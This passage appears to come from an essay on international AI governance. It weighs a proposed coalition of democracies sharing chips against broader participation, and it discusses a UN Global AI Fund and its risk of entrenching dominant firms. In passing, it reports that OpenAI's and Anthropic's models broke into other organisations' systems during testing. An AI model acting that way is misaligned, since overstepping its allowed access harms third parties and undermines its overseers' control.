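All four strategies seek influence through hardware or the companies that supply it, which some people think is the wrong basis for deciding who makes the rules. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips and restrict adversaries' access to them. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that the dangers would also reach countries outside the coalition. A biological weapon designed with AI could kill people anywhere, and countries with weak health systems or poor cyber defences would be among the most vulnerable. Ryan wants those countries to have a central part in setting testing and reporting standards, because people expected to follow rules should help write them.

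Ryan also argues on practical grounds that inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, and that some of those are in countries a coalition of democracies would exclude. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspection system included rivals as well as friends for this reason.

One reply is that powerful states will ignore rules made by countries without compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that democracies that fail to build will have little say over how AI changes the world. This is largely right about limits on frontier training, but the EU's AI Act shows that it is too sweeping for AI rules in general. Even where the reply is right about who has power, it does not show that people without power deserve no say.

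Another reply is that AI is better hosted by democracies than by authoritarian states. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments tend to suppress bad news, as the Soviet Union did over Chernobyl, and that a clear lead would let democracies take more time over safety. The first point is a good reason to prefer a data centre in Texas to one in a country where engineers are afraid to report a fault. The second is weaker, because the large American lead did not stop OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from breaking into other organisations' systems during testing. A national lead also does not remove the pressure on American companies to race each other. Neither point explains why someone in Kenya or Peru should have no influence over a risk that begins in Texas.

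A weakness of Ryan's alternative is that broad participation does not guarantee the most powerful state's agreement. Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan concludes from this that work on verification should start early. An earlier start would help with technical problems, but it might not have changed the American decision.

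The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty won wide support despite being unequal. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons but promised the others help with civilian nuclear technology. An AI agreement could similarly offer countries access to compute in return for accepting rules. The UN has been discussing a Global AI Fund that would offer something like the access half of that bargain, helping countries obtain computing power, models and training.

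In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) warns that the fund could strengthen the companies that already dominate. If these companies contributed cloud credits, models and expertise, recipients would learn to build on their products and might later have to pay for them. A country could have its own data centre, run by a domestic firm, and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. McNeil argues that the UN is pursuing two aims, spreading AI quickly and reducing the concentration of power over it, and that progress on the first can set back the second.

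The fund's designers could reduce this risk by paying for open-weight models and requiring contracts that let a country change supplier. They could also give the money directly to governments, so that no company decided what each country received. Much of the money would still go to American chip designers, because Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips to replace theirs.
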